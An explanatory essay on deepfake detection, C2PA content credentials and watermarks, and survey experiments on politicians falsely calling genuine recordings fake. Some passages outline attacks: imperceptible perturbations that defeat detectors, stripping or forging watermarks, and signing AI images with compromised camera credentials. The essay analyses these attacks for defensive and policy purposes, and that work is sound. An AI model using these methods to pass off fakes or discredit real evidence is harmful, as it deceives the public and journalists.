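By the time a recording is disputed, platforms and messaging apps have usually compressed it, and people may have cropped it or filmed it off a screen. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a group of forensic experts who examine suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak review the group's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and call platforms' changes to files one of the biggest obstacles the experts face. A video that seemed to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for detectors to be useful. Loud music obscured the traces that detectors look for in a recording attributed to Georgia's president, and overlapping voices did the same in an Indian politician's phone call. Detectors couldn't determine whether a walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan was genuine because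 radio sound differs from the speech in their training data. They did well on a clip attributed to Vladimir Putin in which one person spoke with no background noise.

Most ordinary degradation of a recording hides the signs of AI, so it makes fakes look genuine. In tests that WITNESS staff ran in February 2024 and GIJN republished, a detector rated a downloaded copy of a fake Joe Biden phone call 74% likely to be fake, and rated a re-recording of the same call highly likely to be real. The tools have changed since then, but the tests suggest that any finding that a recording is genuine could be wrong, because a poor copy of a fake can pass once the signs of AI are lost.

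Processing that uses AI can make genuine recordings look fake. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that a detector labelled 82% of genuine speech as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned it up. The words and the speaker's voice were unchanged, but the software had left traces like those of a voice generator. Neural codecs, which compress sound by having a neural network rebuild it at the other end, can cause a similar problem. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such codecs at low bitrates mainly made detectors worse at recognising genuine speech, while a third did more harm to the detection of fakes. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that neural codecs reduce accuracy more than conventional compression such as MP3, though conventional compression reduces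 it too. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) lists phone networks, streaming platforms and messaging apps among the places where detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy.

This kind of error is the most useful to someone who wants to deny a genuine recording, because a neural network really has processed the file, although it didn't invent the words. Phone cameras also apply AI to ordinary photographs, and Young and colleagues expect it to become difficult to tell cosmetic changes from those that alter the meaning.

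How far a detector can be trusted also depends on the language and the speaker. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that detectors lack training data for local languages, accents and public figures. *DeepFense* (2026) compared speech detectors across 23 languages. When the detectors were trained on one collection, their equal error rates differed by 25 to 31 percentage points between the easiest and hardest languages. German was the hardest overall, while Estonian and Maltese were easy, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. After training on another collection, one type of detector varied by only 2 points. In *SCDF* (2025), the differences between languages were statistically significant for fake speech but not for genuine speech. One dataset isn't enough to be sure, but if that holds more widely, detectors mostly miss more fakes in some languages, and speakers of neglected languages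 are not much more likely to have genuine recordings flagged.

Confirming that a recording is genuine is harder than finding a fake. When a candidate for vice president of Ghana called a video of his own speech a deepfake, WITNESS's experts concluded that it was authentic but had trouble producing evidence. A detector can flag a distorted region in a fake, but a real video has no comparable feature to flag.

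### Deliberate alteration

Hashmi and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to fool the detectors. They altered images by amounts too small to notice, designing each alteration against a particular detector. Accuracy fell below 2% for all twenty detectors, with OmniAID dropping from 93% to zero.

Attacks of this kind also work on genuine images. The alterations made a detector label as fake between 96% and 100% of the genuine images it had previously classified correctly. In principle, someone could therefore get a real photograph flagged as fake. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the detector in detail, which outsiders seldom do with a commercial product. It also produces a new file, so anyone with an earlier copy can check that copy too and compare the two. Viewers who see only a screenshot of the result can't rerun the check or compare the files.

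Retraining recovers some of the lost accuracy. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers without access to a detector's internal workings succeeded 41% of the time, which fell to 2% after developers trained the detector on the altered images. Young and colleagues expect this to stop less sophisticated attackers but don't suggest it would stop everyone. They also cite earlier research in which attacks reduced the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%, when the detector was set to give few false positives.

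Their other advice is to give detectors only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries, and hide the confidence score, since an attacker can use the score to learn how the detector works. Anlen and Wojciak want nearly the reverse. They report that fact-checkers struggle to interpret bare scores, and they ask for tools that explain what they were trained on, where in a clip the suspected manipulation is, and when the result is unreliable. Both sides have a good case. Withholding the reasons for a verdict makes a detector harder to fool, but it also makes the verdict easier for a liar to dismiss and leaves fact-checkers unable to show why a genuine recording was wrongly flagged.

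### Certifying a photograph by trying to copy it

Hashmi and colleagues think that a picture's content can never show whether AI made it, because a good enough generator could produce exactly the same picture as a camera. Their proposed tool would check whether any known generator can reproduce the picture.

The software writes a caption for the image. It then runs a generator backwards to find the random starting point that would lead to something like the image, and runs it forwards again to make a copy. It compares the copy with the original on pixels, structure, perceived similarity and meaning, and combines the results into one score. Generators tend to copy AI-made images more faithfully than they copy photographs. If any of the tested generators makes a close enough copy, the tool does not certify the image and provides the copy as evidence. If none does, it certifies the image as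 authentic relative to those generators on that date.

Hashmi and colleagues set a separate threshold for "close enough" for each generator, so that at most 1% of its images would wrongly get a certificate. Most of the twenty ordinary detectors, including OmniAID with its 93% accuracy, could clear almost no genuine images when held to the same standard. The thresholds also held up against the tiny alterations that had defeated the detectors. Altering a genuine image can still keep it from getting a certificate, but the tool would then only decline to answer and would not call the image fake.

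The 1% limit protects people from fakes, but it doesn't guarantee that a genuine photograph will be accepted. A genuine photograph may be refused because a generator can copy it. Hashmi and colleagues call such a picture "plausibly deniable", since anybody with the generator could have made it. Simple scenes are usually easier to copy, but a complicated one can also be easy if the generator was trained on a lot of similar material.

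They also scored 3,000 images from Reddit. With a threshold suited to a generator from 2022, 1,116 of them (37%) would qualify for a certificate. With thresholds for generators from 2024, only 55 to 79 would (about 2 to 3%). These figures don't show how many genuine photographs have become deniable, because the collection included memes, screenshots and AI art, and nobody had checked which images were genuine. All the scores also came from copies by a single 2024 generator, with only the threshold changing. Still, better generators need stricter thresholds, so certificates will become rarer, and old ones may have to be withdrawn when a new generator comes out.

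A photograph isn't plausibly deniable just because a generator can copy it. The software starts from the photograph itself, and copying a picture is much easier than inventing it. Suppose a leaked photograph shows a minister at dinner with a contractor, and a generator can reproduce it. A forger without the original would still have had to come up with the restaurant, the clothes and the seating, and get them right wherever somebody could check. The copy shows that a generator can produce the pixels, but it is little evidence about whether the dinner took place. A minister's spokesman would probably leave this out when quoting the words "plausibly deniable" from a forensic tool.

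Hashmi and colleagues say nobody should base a legal or journalistic decision on their method's output alone. The method takes about 12 seconds per image for each generator, which suits an investigation better than a social media feed. They have done only a preliminary test on video, with 100 clips.

### Asking a crowd

In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, student volunteers acted as detectors, watching silent five-second clips. They recognised only 53% of the new fakes and called 24% of the genuine clips fake.

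Groups that can discuss a clip might do better. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether AI made the pictures and videos they post. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it after twelve hours with its summary of the group's opinion. Elmas compared the answer with the group's opinion for 285 such posts. The group was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of 119 AI posts and called 55 of 166 genuine posts AI, a false positive rate of 33%.

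The forum did worse than nearly every tool in Yu and colleagues' test, but the comparison is unfair to it because people who post challenges like to choose things that look odd. More worryingly, the odds that the group would mistake a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month over about a year. The group also got better at spotting AI posts, so its overall accuracy didn't fall significantly, but its members seem to have become more suspicious of posts in general.

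Their reasons help explain the errors. About 70% of the reasoning in comments relied on how things looked or sounded, such as lighting, hands or background text, and only 4% involved tracing the picture to its source. Tracing was over four times as common in the bot's summaries of the group's arguments as in the comments, so the discussion did make the better evidence more prominent once someone had found it.

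## What can content credentials and watermarks prove?

A detector analyzes the contents of a finished file. Content credentials and watermarks depend on a camera or AI generator marking the file when creating it, so that software can check for the mark later. A mark that survives is usually stronger evidence than a detector's result. But credentials and watermarks provide evidence of different things, and people can use either to discredit a genuine recording.

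### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose a reporter uses a camera that supports the C2PA standard to photograph a minister leaving a contractor's house. The camera computes a hard hash of the picture, which, unlike the soft hashes used in fingerprinting, changes if anyone alters the file at all. It writes the hash into a record called a manifest, along with statements about the picture, such as when the camera took it and whether AI played a part.

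The camera then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key made the signature and that nobody has changed the manifest since. A certificate links the public key to a particular product, which must pass a security evaluation to get the certificate. C2PA, the coalition that maintains the standard, publishes a trust list of the authorities that may issue these certificates. C2PA (2025) also describes a trust list for services that time-stamp signatures. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, allows software to check a time-stamped signature long after the camera made it.

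A newspaper that receives the picture can open it in software that reads credentials. The software checks the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on the trust list, and compares a new hash of the picture with the one in the manifest. The credential is valid only if all three checks succeed.

If the newspaper crops the picture in a program that supports credentials, the program adds a new manifest that lists the crop and includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". The edited file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so nobody can recompute the camera's hash from it. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing program checks the original when somebody adds it and records the result. Later readers have to trust that record. If the newspaper crops the picture in an ordinary program and signs it afterwards, the record may not mention the crop, and the new signer implicitly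 vouches for it. A newspaper that expects a denial should keep the original file.

### What a valid credential shows

A valid credential shows that a particular product signed this file and that nobody has altered the file since. A staged scene or a false caption can still come with a valid credential.

The minister can therefore still say that the visit was innocent, but it becomes much harder to say that AI made the picture. The minister would have to suggest that somebody photographed a screen, found a flaw in the camera or got hold of a signing key. A journalist can investigate these specific claims, unlike the suggestion that "one has to doubt". The earlier calculations assumed that nobody could put a valid signature on a fake, which is closer to the truth for some devices than for others.

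### Reading a watermark

A generator that uses SynthID adds an invisible pattern to a picture as it produces it. Detection software can often still find the pattern in a screenshot, whereas taking a screenshot would destroy a credential. Detection is statistical, so the software can miss a watermark or, more rarely, find one that isn't there. A watermark also holds less information than a credential, and may hold only a reference number. OpenAI's developer documentation shows its software returning the issuer, the model and the time of creation when it finds a credential in an image.

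Lead Stories checked the bear-cub video with Hive, an AI detector, and with OpenAI's Verify tool. Hive rated a nine-second clip 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. Verify found a SynthID mark in a still from the video, which was better evidence because such a mark normally comes from OpenAI's software, whereas Hive's figure is an estimate.

Finding a mark doesn't prove that content is fake, though. OpenAI says a mark indicates that content was "generated by, or exported from," its tools, but doesn't confirm who made it or whether anyone has edited it. Its Verify page offers to check whether a file "was processed by" those tools, which would also describe a genuine photograph retouched in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page lists images and audio as the content it marks, but not video, so somebody may have animated an OpenAI picture of the bear cub with another program, though the video would still be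 fake.

A missing mark shows very little. The file may have been made before its generator's maker adopted watermarks, compression or cropping may have damaged the mark, or the generator may belong to another company. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches Free Tool to Detect AI-Generated Images Amid Deepfake Rise* notes that Verify can't check pictures from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, and Google's Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI tools. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe SynthID as an aid to expert users, which seems right, since the user has to know which detection tool to try.

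Finding a mark is stronger evidence than not finding one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contested pictures are fake, as in the earlier examples, and that a check finds a surviving mark in 60 of the fakes and, by mistake, in one genuine picture. A picture with a mark is then 98% likely to be fake. A picture without one is still 15% likely to be fake, not much below the original 20%.

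That 98% would fall if many genuine pictures carried marks, and some now do. Apple's iOS 27.2 puts SynthID on pictures from its Image Playground generator and on some photographs edited with AI, according to Chawake's (2026) *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*. KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos* lists Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects, among the editing tools that add the mark to real photographs. If phones marked 40 of the 800 genuine pictures in the example, a marked picture would be 60% likely to be fake. The mark would still be excellent evidence that AI had changed something, even if the change was just the removal of a rubbish bin from the background.

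### Which products carry which marks

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why a company might use both methods. Credentials give more detail but are easily lost, and a watermark still provides a basic signal when they are gone. OpenAI has attached credentials to images since 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Around the time Verify launched, Nvidia, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs announced support for both systems.

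Camera makers mostly use C2PA. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* lists Sony, Leica, Nikon and Canon, though only some of their models sign photographs. Apple has its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro.

| Where the file comes from | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Images from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API | Content credentials and SynthID |
| Audio from supported OpenAI tools | SynthID |
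| Google's AI tools | SynthID |
| Apple's Image Playground and some AI photo edits | SynthID |
| Google Pixel 10 camera | Content credentials |
| Some Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon cameras | Content credentials |
| iPhone 18 Pro in Reference mode | Apple's own signature |

Someone who wants to deceive can avoid all of these by using an open-source generator, which needn't add any mark.

### Sixty results, twenty of them reliable

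Young and colleagues tried to work out which results a checking tool could safely show the public. They imagined a company that creates and signs a picture in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint, and keeps databases linking the watermark and fingerprint to the signed manifest. They then listed what a checker might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest may match the file, not match it, or be missing, while the watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results.

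They list 60 combinations, and only 20 of them give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed. In 16 of the 20, a valid manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, so the other checks don't matter. In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of the right manifest, and the hash in that copy matches the file. The remaining 40 give weak evidence or none. In some of them, only the fingerprint matches, and a person would have to compare the pictures.

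The combinations aren't equally common, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find nothing useful until C2PA becomes more widely used.

Recovery through the watermark is also limited because the hash still has to match exactly, so it fully works only for a picture that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a messaging app has compressed the picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right record, but the hash won't match. The checker then knows that the picture probably comes from a signed one, but not what has changed since. Many disputed recordings are in this state because they have passed through platforms that compress them.

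The exercise also assumes that the picture is created in a data centre, as many AI images are. Genuine recordings are made on phones or cameras, so the study's most reliable results are easiest to get for synthetic pictures. Yet Young and colleagues think that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against the claim that a genuine recording is fake.

### Why an ordinary camera falls short

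A company that signs pictures in its own data centre controls the signing software and has good reason to protect it, but a person who wants to pass off a fake may own the camera or computer that signs it. On most computers, the owner can modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special chips can prevent anyone from copying the private key, but they do much less to prevent another program from using it. A fake signed this way would have a valid signature and a matching hash, but its manifest would falsely state that a camera took the picture.

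Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. They expect careless signing on personal devices to cause some genuine content to be marked as synthetic and some synthetic content to be marked as genuine.

A flaw in Nikon's Z6 III let the camera sign pictures that it hadn't taken. Nikon introduced content credentials on the camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed the fault on 4 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, later got his own camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, without needing to steal a key.

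A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip where programs run without the owner being able to alter them, makes this harder. The enclave can hold the private key, write the manifest and sign it. It also needs a protected connection to the camera's sensor, or an attacker could feed it a fake picture to sign. Phones are well suited to this design because both Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's protections. Laptops and desktops would need much more redesign.

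C2PA now grades products by how well they protect the process. *C2PA conformance program*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes credentials, describes two assurance levels, which the certificate records. An individual device may get a lower level than its model's maximum. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

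Apple starts the protection earlier, at the sensor. Apple (2026) says that the main camera sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro can sign every pixel it captures. Gregory (2026) explains the steps in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Each sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can process it, and the phone stores the result like a film negative. If the user wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the data as little as possible and add Apple's signature. The user can then compare the edited photograph with what the sensor recorded.

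Gregory, who has worked on such tools at WITNESS for more than a decade and whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this the most reliable way yet to show that a photograph is real. Every developed picture carries the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer, which could matter a great deal to someone leaking a photograph of a minister. But the user has to turn on Reference mode beforehand, and someone who happens to see the minister may not have it on.

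InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers online raised an objection to Reference Image. Someone could display a fake on a good screen and photograph it, and the sensor would correctly sign the photo. Apple also checks for raw data that its sensors shouldn't produce, but Gregory found nothing in Apple's technical paper about whether this check looks for photographs of screens.

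### Making a genuine photograph look like AI

Reversal attacks don't require forgery. In Young and colleagues' main example, an attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. Suppose the attacker fills in a patch of sky in the picture of the minister. The tool adds a watermark and signs a manifest, which accurately records that AI modified part of the picture.

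If someone uses AI to retouch the sky in a real photo of a minister, a crude checker might read only the watermark and describe the photo as AI-generated or AI-modified. The minister's spokesman can post a screenshot of that result, and many people will take it to mean that the minister was never there. All the software has worked as intended, but people are misled because the same short label covers both a retouched photo and a picture that AI invented.

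Young and colleagues propose a checker that shows more of the record by reading the manifest, displaying a thumbnail of the original and outlining the area that changed. A viewer could then see that the AI tool had altered the sky but not the minister.

This works only while the checker can recover the manifest. If somebody posts the retouched picture on a platform that removes credentials and compresses images, the watermark may be all that remains, and the checker would have no outline to show. Young and colleagues' advice to publish only high-confidence results would rule out showing a result based on the watermark alone. But Verify does report a watermark when it finds nothing else, and a watermark was the only mark Lead Stories mentioned finding in the bear-cub still. A rule strict enough to stop the attack on the minister's picture would probably also have withheld a correct result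 about the bear cub from the public.

I would not make that choice the same way for every tool, since the harm from each error depends on the picture. For a disputed recording of a public figure, wrongly supporting a denial seems the worse mistake, and the tool could at least word its result as "AI changed or made some part of this file".

The best defense against a reversal attack is an earlier copy. If the reporter still has the original camera file, anyone can compare it with the retouched one, and if the original is signed, it also shows when the camera took the photo. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared database, so that checkers could find the original record even if someone else has signed a later version as synthetic.

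### Giving a fake a camera's credential

In the opposite case, the attacker generates a picture, removes the generator's marks and signs it again with a claim that a camera took it. Young and colleagues imagine an attacker doing this with a certificate stolen from a device. A checker would show the picture as camera-made unless somebody had reported the theft and the maintainers of the trust list had acted on it.

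Fakes like this also make genuine pictures easier to deny, because anyone shown in a signed picture can point to known fakes that were signed too. The usual remedy is to revoke the certificates involved, which tells checkers to stop accepting them, but this also affects honest users. After the fault in the Z6 III, Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service and told customers that the credentials on their photographs, even genuine ones, no longer counted as proof.

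Revocation also works only if checkers look for it. According to PetaPixel, the available C2PA tools did not do so by default in September 2025, so Horshack's pug still passed unless a user changed the settings. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default. Until the defaults change, revocation formally invalidates honest photographers' credentials without stopping the fake from passing by default.

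Apple can revoke all images from a single sensor, without affecting other phones, if that sensor's photographs drift too far from what the hardware should produce. The check relies partly on a private AI model that scores the raw data, so a photographer whose pictures Apple rejects may struggle to find out why.

### Removing and forging marks

Removing marks is much easier than forging them. Some social media sites delete credentials on upload, and screenshots don't preserve them. Young and colleagues also cite methods that remove strong watermarks with almost no visible damage. Removing a credential from a genuine recording takes away the best evidence against a denial, though it doesn't make the recording test as synthetic. An attacker might also overload a checking service so that nobody can use it when it is most needed.

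Forging a watermark means adding an AI generator's hidden mark to a genuine picture without using the generator. This is difficult but possible, either by working out how the watermark functions or by copying the pattern from another picture. A watermark reader would find a real reference number that belongs to a different file. Comparing the picture's fingerprint with the one stored for that number could reveal the forgery, but a public reader that reports only "watermark found" would miss it. Young and colleagues recommend using several watermarks or separate keys, and being ready to switch methods once an attacker has learned the current one.

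Visible marks offer hardly any security. Anybody can paste the content credentials logo onto a picture, or crop a generator's logo off.

### What the viewer sees

Much of the protection a credential offers depends on how a website presents it. In examples Young and colleagues collected using one AI-generated picture, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically and let users open it for details. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader chose to declare AI use, which someone trying to deceive people is unlikely to do.

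They want platforms to keep the full manifest and let users download it, even if a feed has room only for a small icon. They also want checkers to ignore unsigned metadata, because a false date on a genuine photograph could make a current event look old. Finally, they want checkers to distinguish credentials signed on well-protected devices from those signed on insecure cameras or computers.

Showing the security level is sensible, but it could also help people deny genuine photographs. A genuine photograph from a cheap camera might carry a low-security warning, which the person in it could cite as a reason to doubt it. A checker could reduce that risk by explaining that the warning is about the device and is not a sign of tampering. Young and colleagues worked through attack scenarios but did not test these displays on people, and they leave the question of how users would understand them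 to later studies.

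## Does calling a genuine recording fake win people over, and does a check undo it?

How much a false denial helps depends on who hears it. Two teams have shown people a real scandal and then a false claim that the evidence was fake, but they reached different conclusions about whether the claim works against video. Other researchers have tested whether fact-checks change people's beliefs, but mostly with fake videos and news headlines, not with genuine recordings that somebody has denied.

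### Five experiments in the United States

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. The first three ran in February, spring and October 2021, and the last two in November 2022. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a politician had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office. In the February 2021 experiment and one of the November 2022 experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of it. In the other three, everyone read text.

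Participants then read a randomly assigned reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name. In some replies, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation about. In others, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents. In replies shown to people who had watched the clip, the politician called it a deepfake. In every experiment except the one in October 2021, a comparison group saw no reply.

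Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one measure of support. The table shows the gain in support from a false claim, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used video. Gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

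| Politician's reply | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments that included a group who saw no reply from the politician, invoking uncertainty about a scandal reported in text raised support by an average of 0.17, and rallying supporters raised it by 0.21. In February 2021, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either false claim. The claims also worked on people Schiff and colleagues had expected to resist them. Rallying supporters raised support by 0.28 in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party.

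Three of the four tests with video found no significant gain from calling the recording fake. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the exception in November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, the midterm elections had just taken place, and a different company had recruited the participants. In a Brookings article for the general public, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, they suggest that false deepfake claims may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows, which Chesney and Citron predicted in 2018.

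The replies to text and to video also made different claims, which may explain part of the gap. The reply to a written report only had to deny the story, while the reply to a video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, a more specific accusation and perhaps a harder one to believe.

The October 2021 experiment compared three replies to a written report: a claim of misinformation that invoked uncertainty, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and an apology. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 more support than the apology. The plain denial earned 0.05 more than the apology, which wasn't a significant difference. The difference between the claim and the plain denial wasn't significant either, so it isn't clear that claiming misinformation works much better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars today may gain no more than liars always did,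 but they point out that a plain denial may itself work better now that people know about fakes.

### Support without belief

In three of the experiments, false claims raised support for the politician without measurably reducing belief in the scandal, though I would have expected them to work by creating doubt. Schiff and colleagues thought their question might have been ambiguous, so in one of the November 2022 experiments they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who saw no reply, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two false claims.

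That is a real drop. Most of the people who stopped believing seem to have moved only to the middle of the scale, but that is enough for plausible deniability. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 31% to 36% after the claim about uncertainty and to 38% after the one about opponents.

False claims did not change trust in the media in any of the four experiments that compared them with no reply. Only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no reply said they trusted the media, so trust was already low.

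### A German experiment with video

Grohmann and colleagues doubted that video was as safe from false denials as the American results implied. In early 2024 they recruited people through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site. They excluded 44 of the 226 respondents as careless, leaving 182. Almost two thirds were students, and the average age was about 30.

Each participant watched genuine footage of an American politician slurring through a speech. It showed either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or claimed that the video was a deepfake.

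| Average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Phelan: deepfake claim | Phelan: apology | Comey: deepfake claim | Comey: apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The false claim raised the leadership rating by about one standard deviation, a very large effect for a single short statement. It also made people more inclined to think a genuine video was manipulated. Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the groups, although people who suspected manipulation tended to trust the media less.

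Leadership ratings after the deepfake claim were close to 4, the middle of the scale, so the claim mostly spared the politicians the low ratings that came with the apology. Even among people who had read an apology for what Phelan's clip showed, the clip scored about 4 for manipulation, which means "undecided" on that scale. It seems some viewers were prepared to suspect the video whatever the politician said about it.

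### Why the results differ

An apology is a weak baseline because in it the politician admits that the video is genuine. The experiment therefore can't show whether the deepfake claim raised suspicion or the apology lowered it. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it used to be the usual response to video evidence, and they suggest that future studies add a group that sees no response.

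Their own analysis suggests that the apology explains much of the gap in leadership ratings. They estimated that belief that the video was manipulated accounted for about 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain, or a sixth. The estimate rests on a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned people to believe that the video was fake. But if it is roughly right, most of the gain came from something else, and an admission of being drunk at work is an obvious candidate.

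The apology can't be the whole explanation, though. Schiff and colleagues also used an apology as their baseline in October 2021, and found that denial gained only 0.10, even though the scandal was reported in writing, which should have been easier to deny than a video. The kind of scandal may also matter. Apologising for an insensitive remark can make a politician look mature, but apologising for slurring through a speech concedes a weakness in the qualities that the leadership questions measured, such as competence and reliability. The American participants also had to say whether they would vote for or donate to a politician, and their answers probably shift less than German students' first impressions of an unfamiliar politician from Connecticut.

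Grohmann and colleagues put more weight on familiarity. People tend to believe familiar information more readily, and American participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar. The German participants had not come across theirs before. If familiarity is the reason, falsely calling a recording fake should work best soon after it leaks, before most people have seen it reported as fact.

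The date of an experiment may also matter. Image and voice generators became available to anyone with a web browser between November 2022 and early 2024, and the only significant result for video in the American experiments came from the later round. But nobody has run the same experiment at both dates with the same kind of participants, so the trend is only a guess. Neither team's data reflect the video generators of 2025 and 2026.

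The Germans had no stake in either politician, and party loyalty could push the real figure up or down. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which partisanship affected people's judgement of genuine videos more than their judgement of deepfakes. Participants often mistook a genuine clip for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal, so a politician's supporters may need little persuading that a real recording is fake.

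The German experiment was also too small to settle the question about media trust. With a sample of 182, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. In October 2021, American participants who read the claim of misinformation trusted the media 0.12 less than those who read an apology, a difference the German experiment would usually miss.

I think the two studies show that falsely calling a written report misinformation helps, at least for a while, and works better than apologising. It is still unclear whether making the same claim about a video works better than staying silent. The best evidence suggests it usually doesn't, but that evidence is four years old.

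### Can a correction take the gain away?

No published experiment seems to have shown people a genuine recording, then a false claim that it is a deepfake, and then a check confirming that it is real. Schiff and colleagues came closest in spring 2021, but their participants all read about the scandal as text. Some then saw a claim of misinformation, and others saw the same claim followed by a fact-checker's statement rejecting it. The claim alone raised support for the politician by 0.08, which was on the border of statistical significance. With the fact-check, support was about the same as if the politician had stayed silent.

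*How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson's brief for policymakers, concludes that debunking effectively eliminates the dividend. That seems too strong to me. The gain was less than half the 0.17 average for claims of this kind, so the fact-check had little to remove, and the difference between a borderline result and a null one can easily be chance. The fact-check was also a written statement about a written story, which is different from a viewer having to weigh a detector's percentage or a camera's signature against a politician's word.

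A check also may not remove the whole gain. Proof that a recording is genuine should undo any support the politician gained by making people doubt it. But in three of the American experiments, people supported the politician more without believing the scandal any less, and proof may not reverse that kind of gain. A fact-check also tells people that the politician lied, though, which may itself reduce support.

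Experiments on fake scandals offer some indirect evidence. In one with 2,085 participants, fake videos falsely implicated a politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos substantially damaged attitudes toward the politician and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or simple editing, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

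A later publication, Petrova's (2026) *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, is less encouraging. It describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. American participants saw either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Dutch participants saw a similar pair of videos, in which the deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, apparently delivering an anti-immigrant speech. People found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Those who had already liked the politicians lowered their opinion the most. A fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.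 By the end of the week, though, most of the damage had faded on its own.

The two experiments' results may differ because one fake was less plausible. Pelosi's supposed speech was so out of character that most viewers probably doubted it from the start, which left little false belief for the fact-check to correct. Any remaining harm came from the impression the video had made. A sex or corruption scandal is easier to believe, so there is more false belief to correct.

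Other studies found results similar to those of the Pelosi experiment. In *Beyond Credibility*, a study of 802 participants, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler found that a deepfake could harm people's views of a politician even though they rated it low in credibility. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which a deepfake showed someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. The video still influenced people after a warning that it was fake.

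These studies corrected false accusations, whereas a checker who vindicates a genuine recording corrects a false denial. The findings probably still apply in part. If a video leaves an impression on people who know it is fake, it should also leave one on people who have been wrongly persuaded that it is fake, so a politician whose denial succeeds would not regain all the support lost because of the recording. This would also help explain why the American participants who watched a clip were harder to win back than those who read a transcript.

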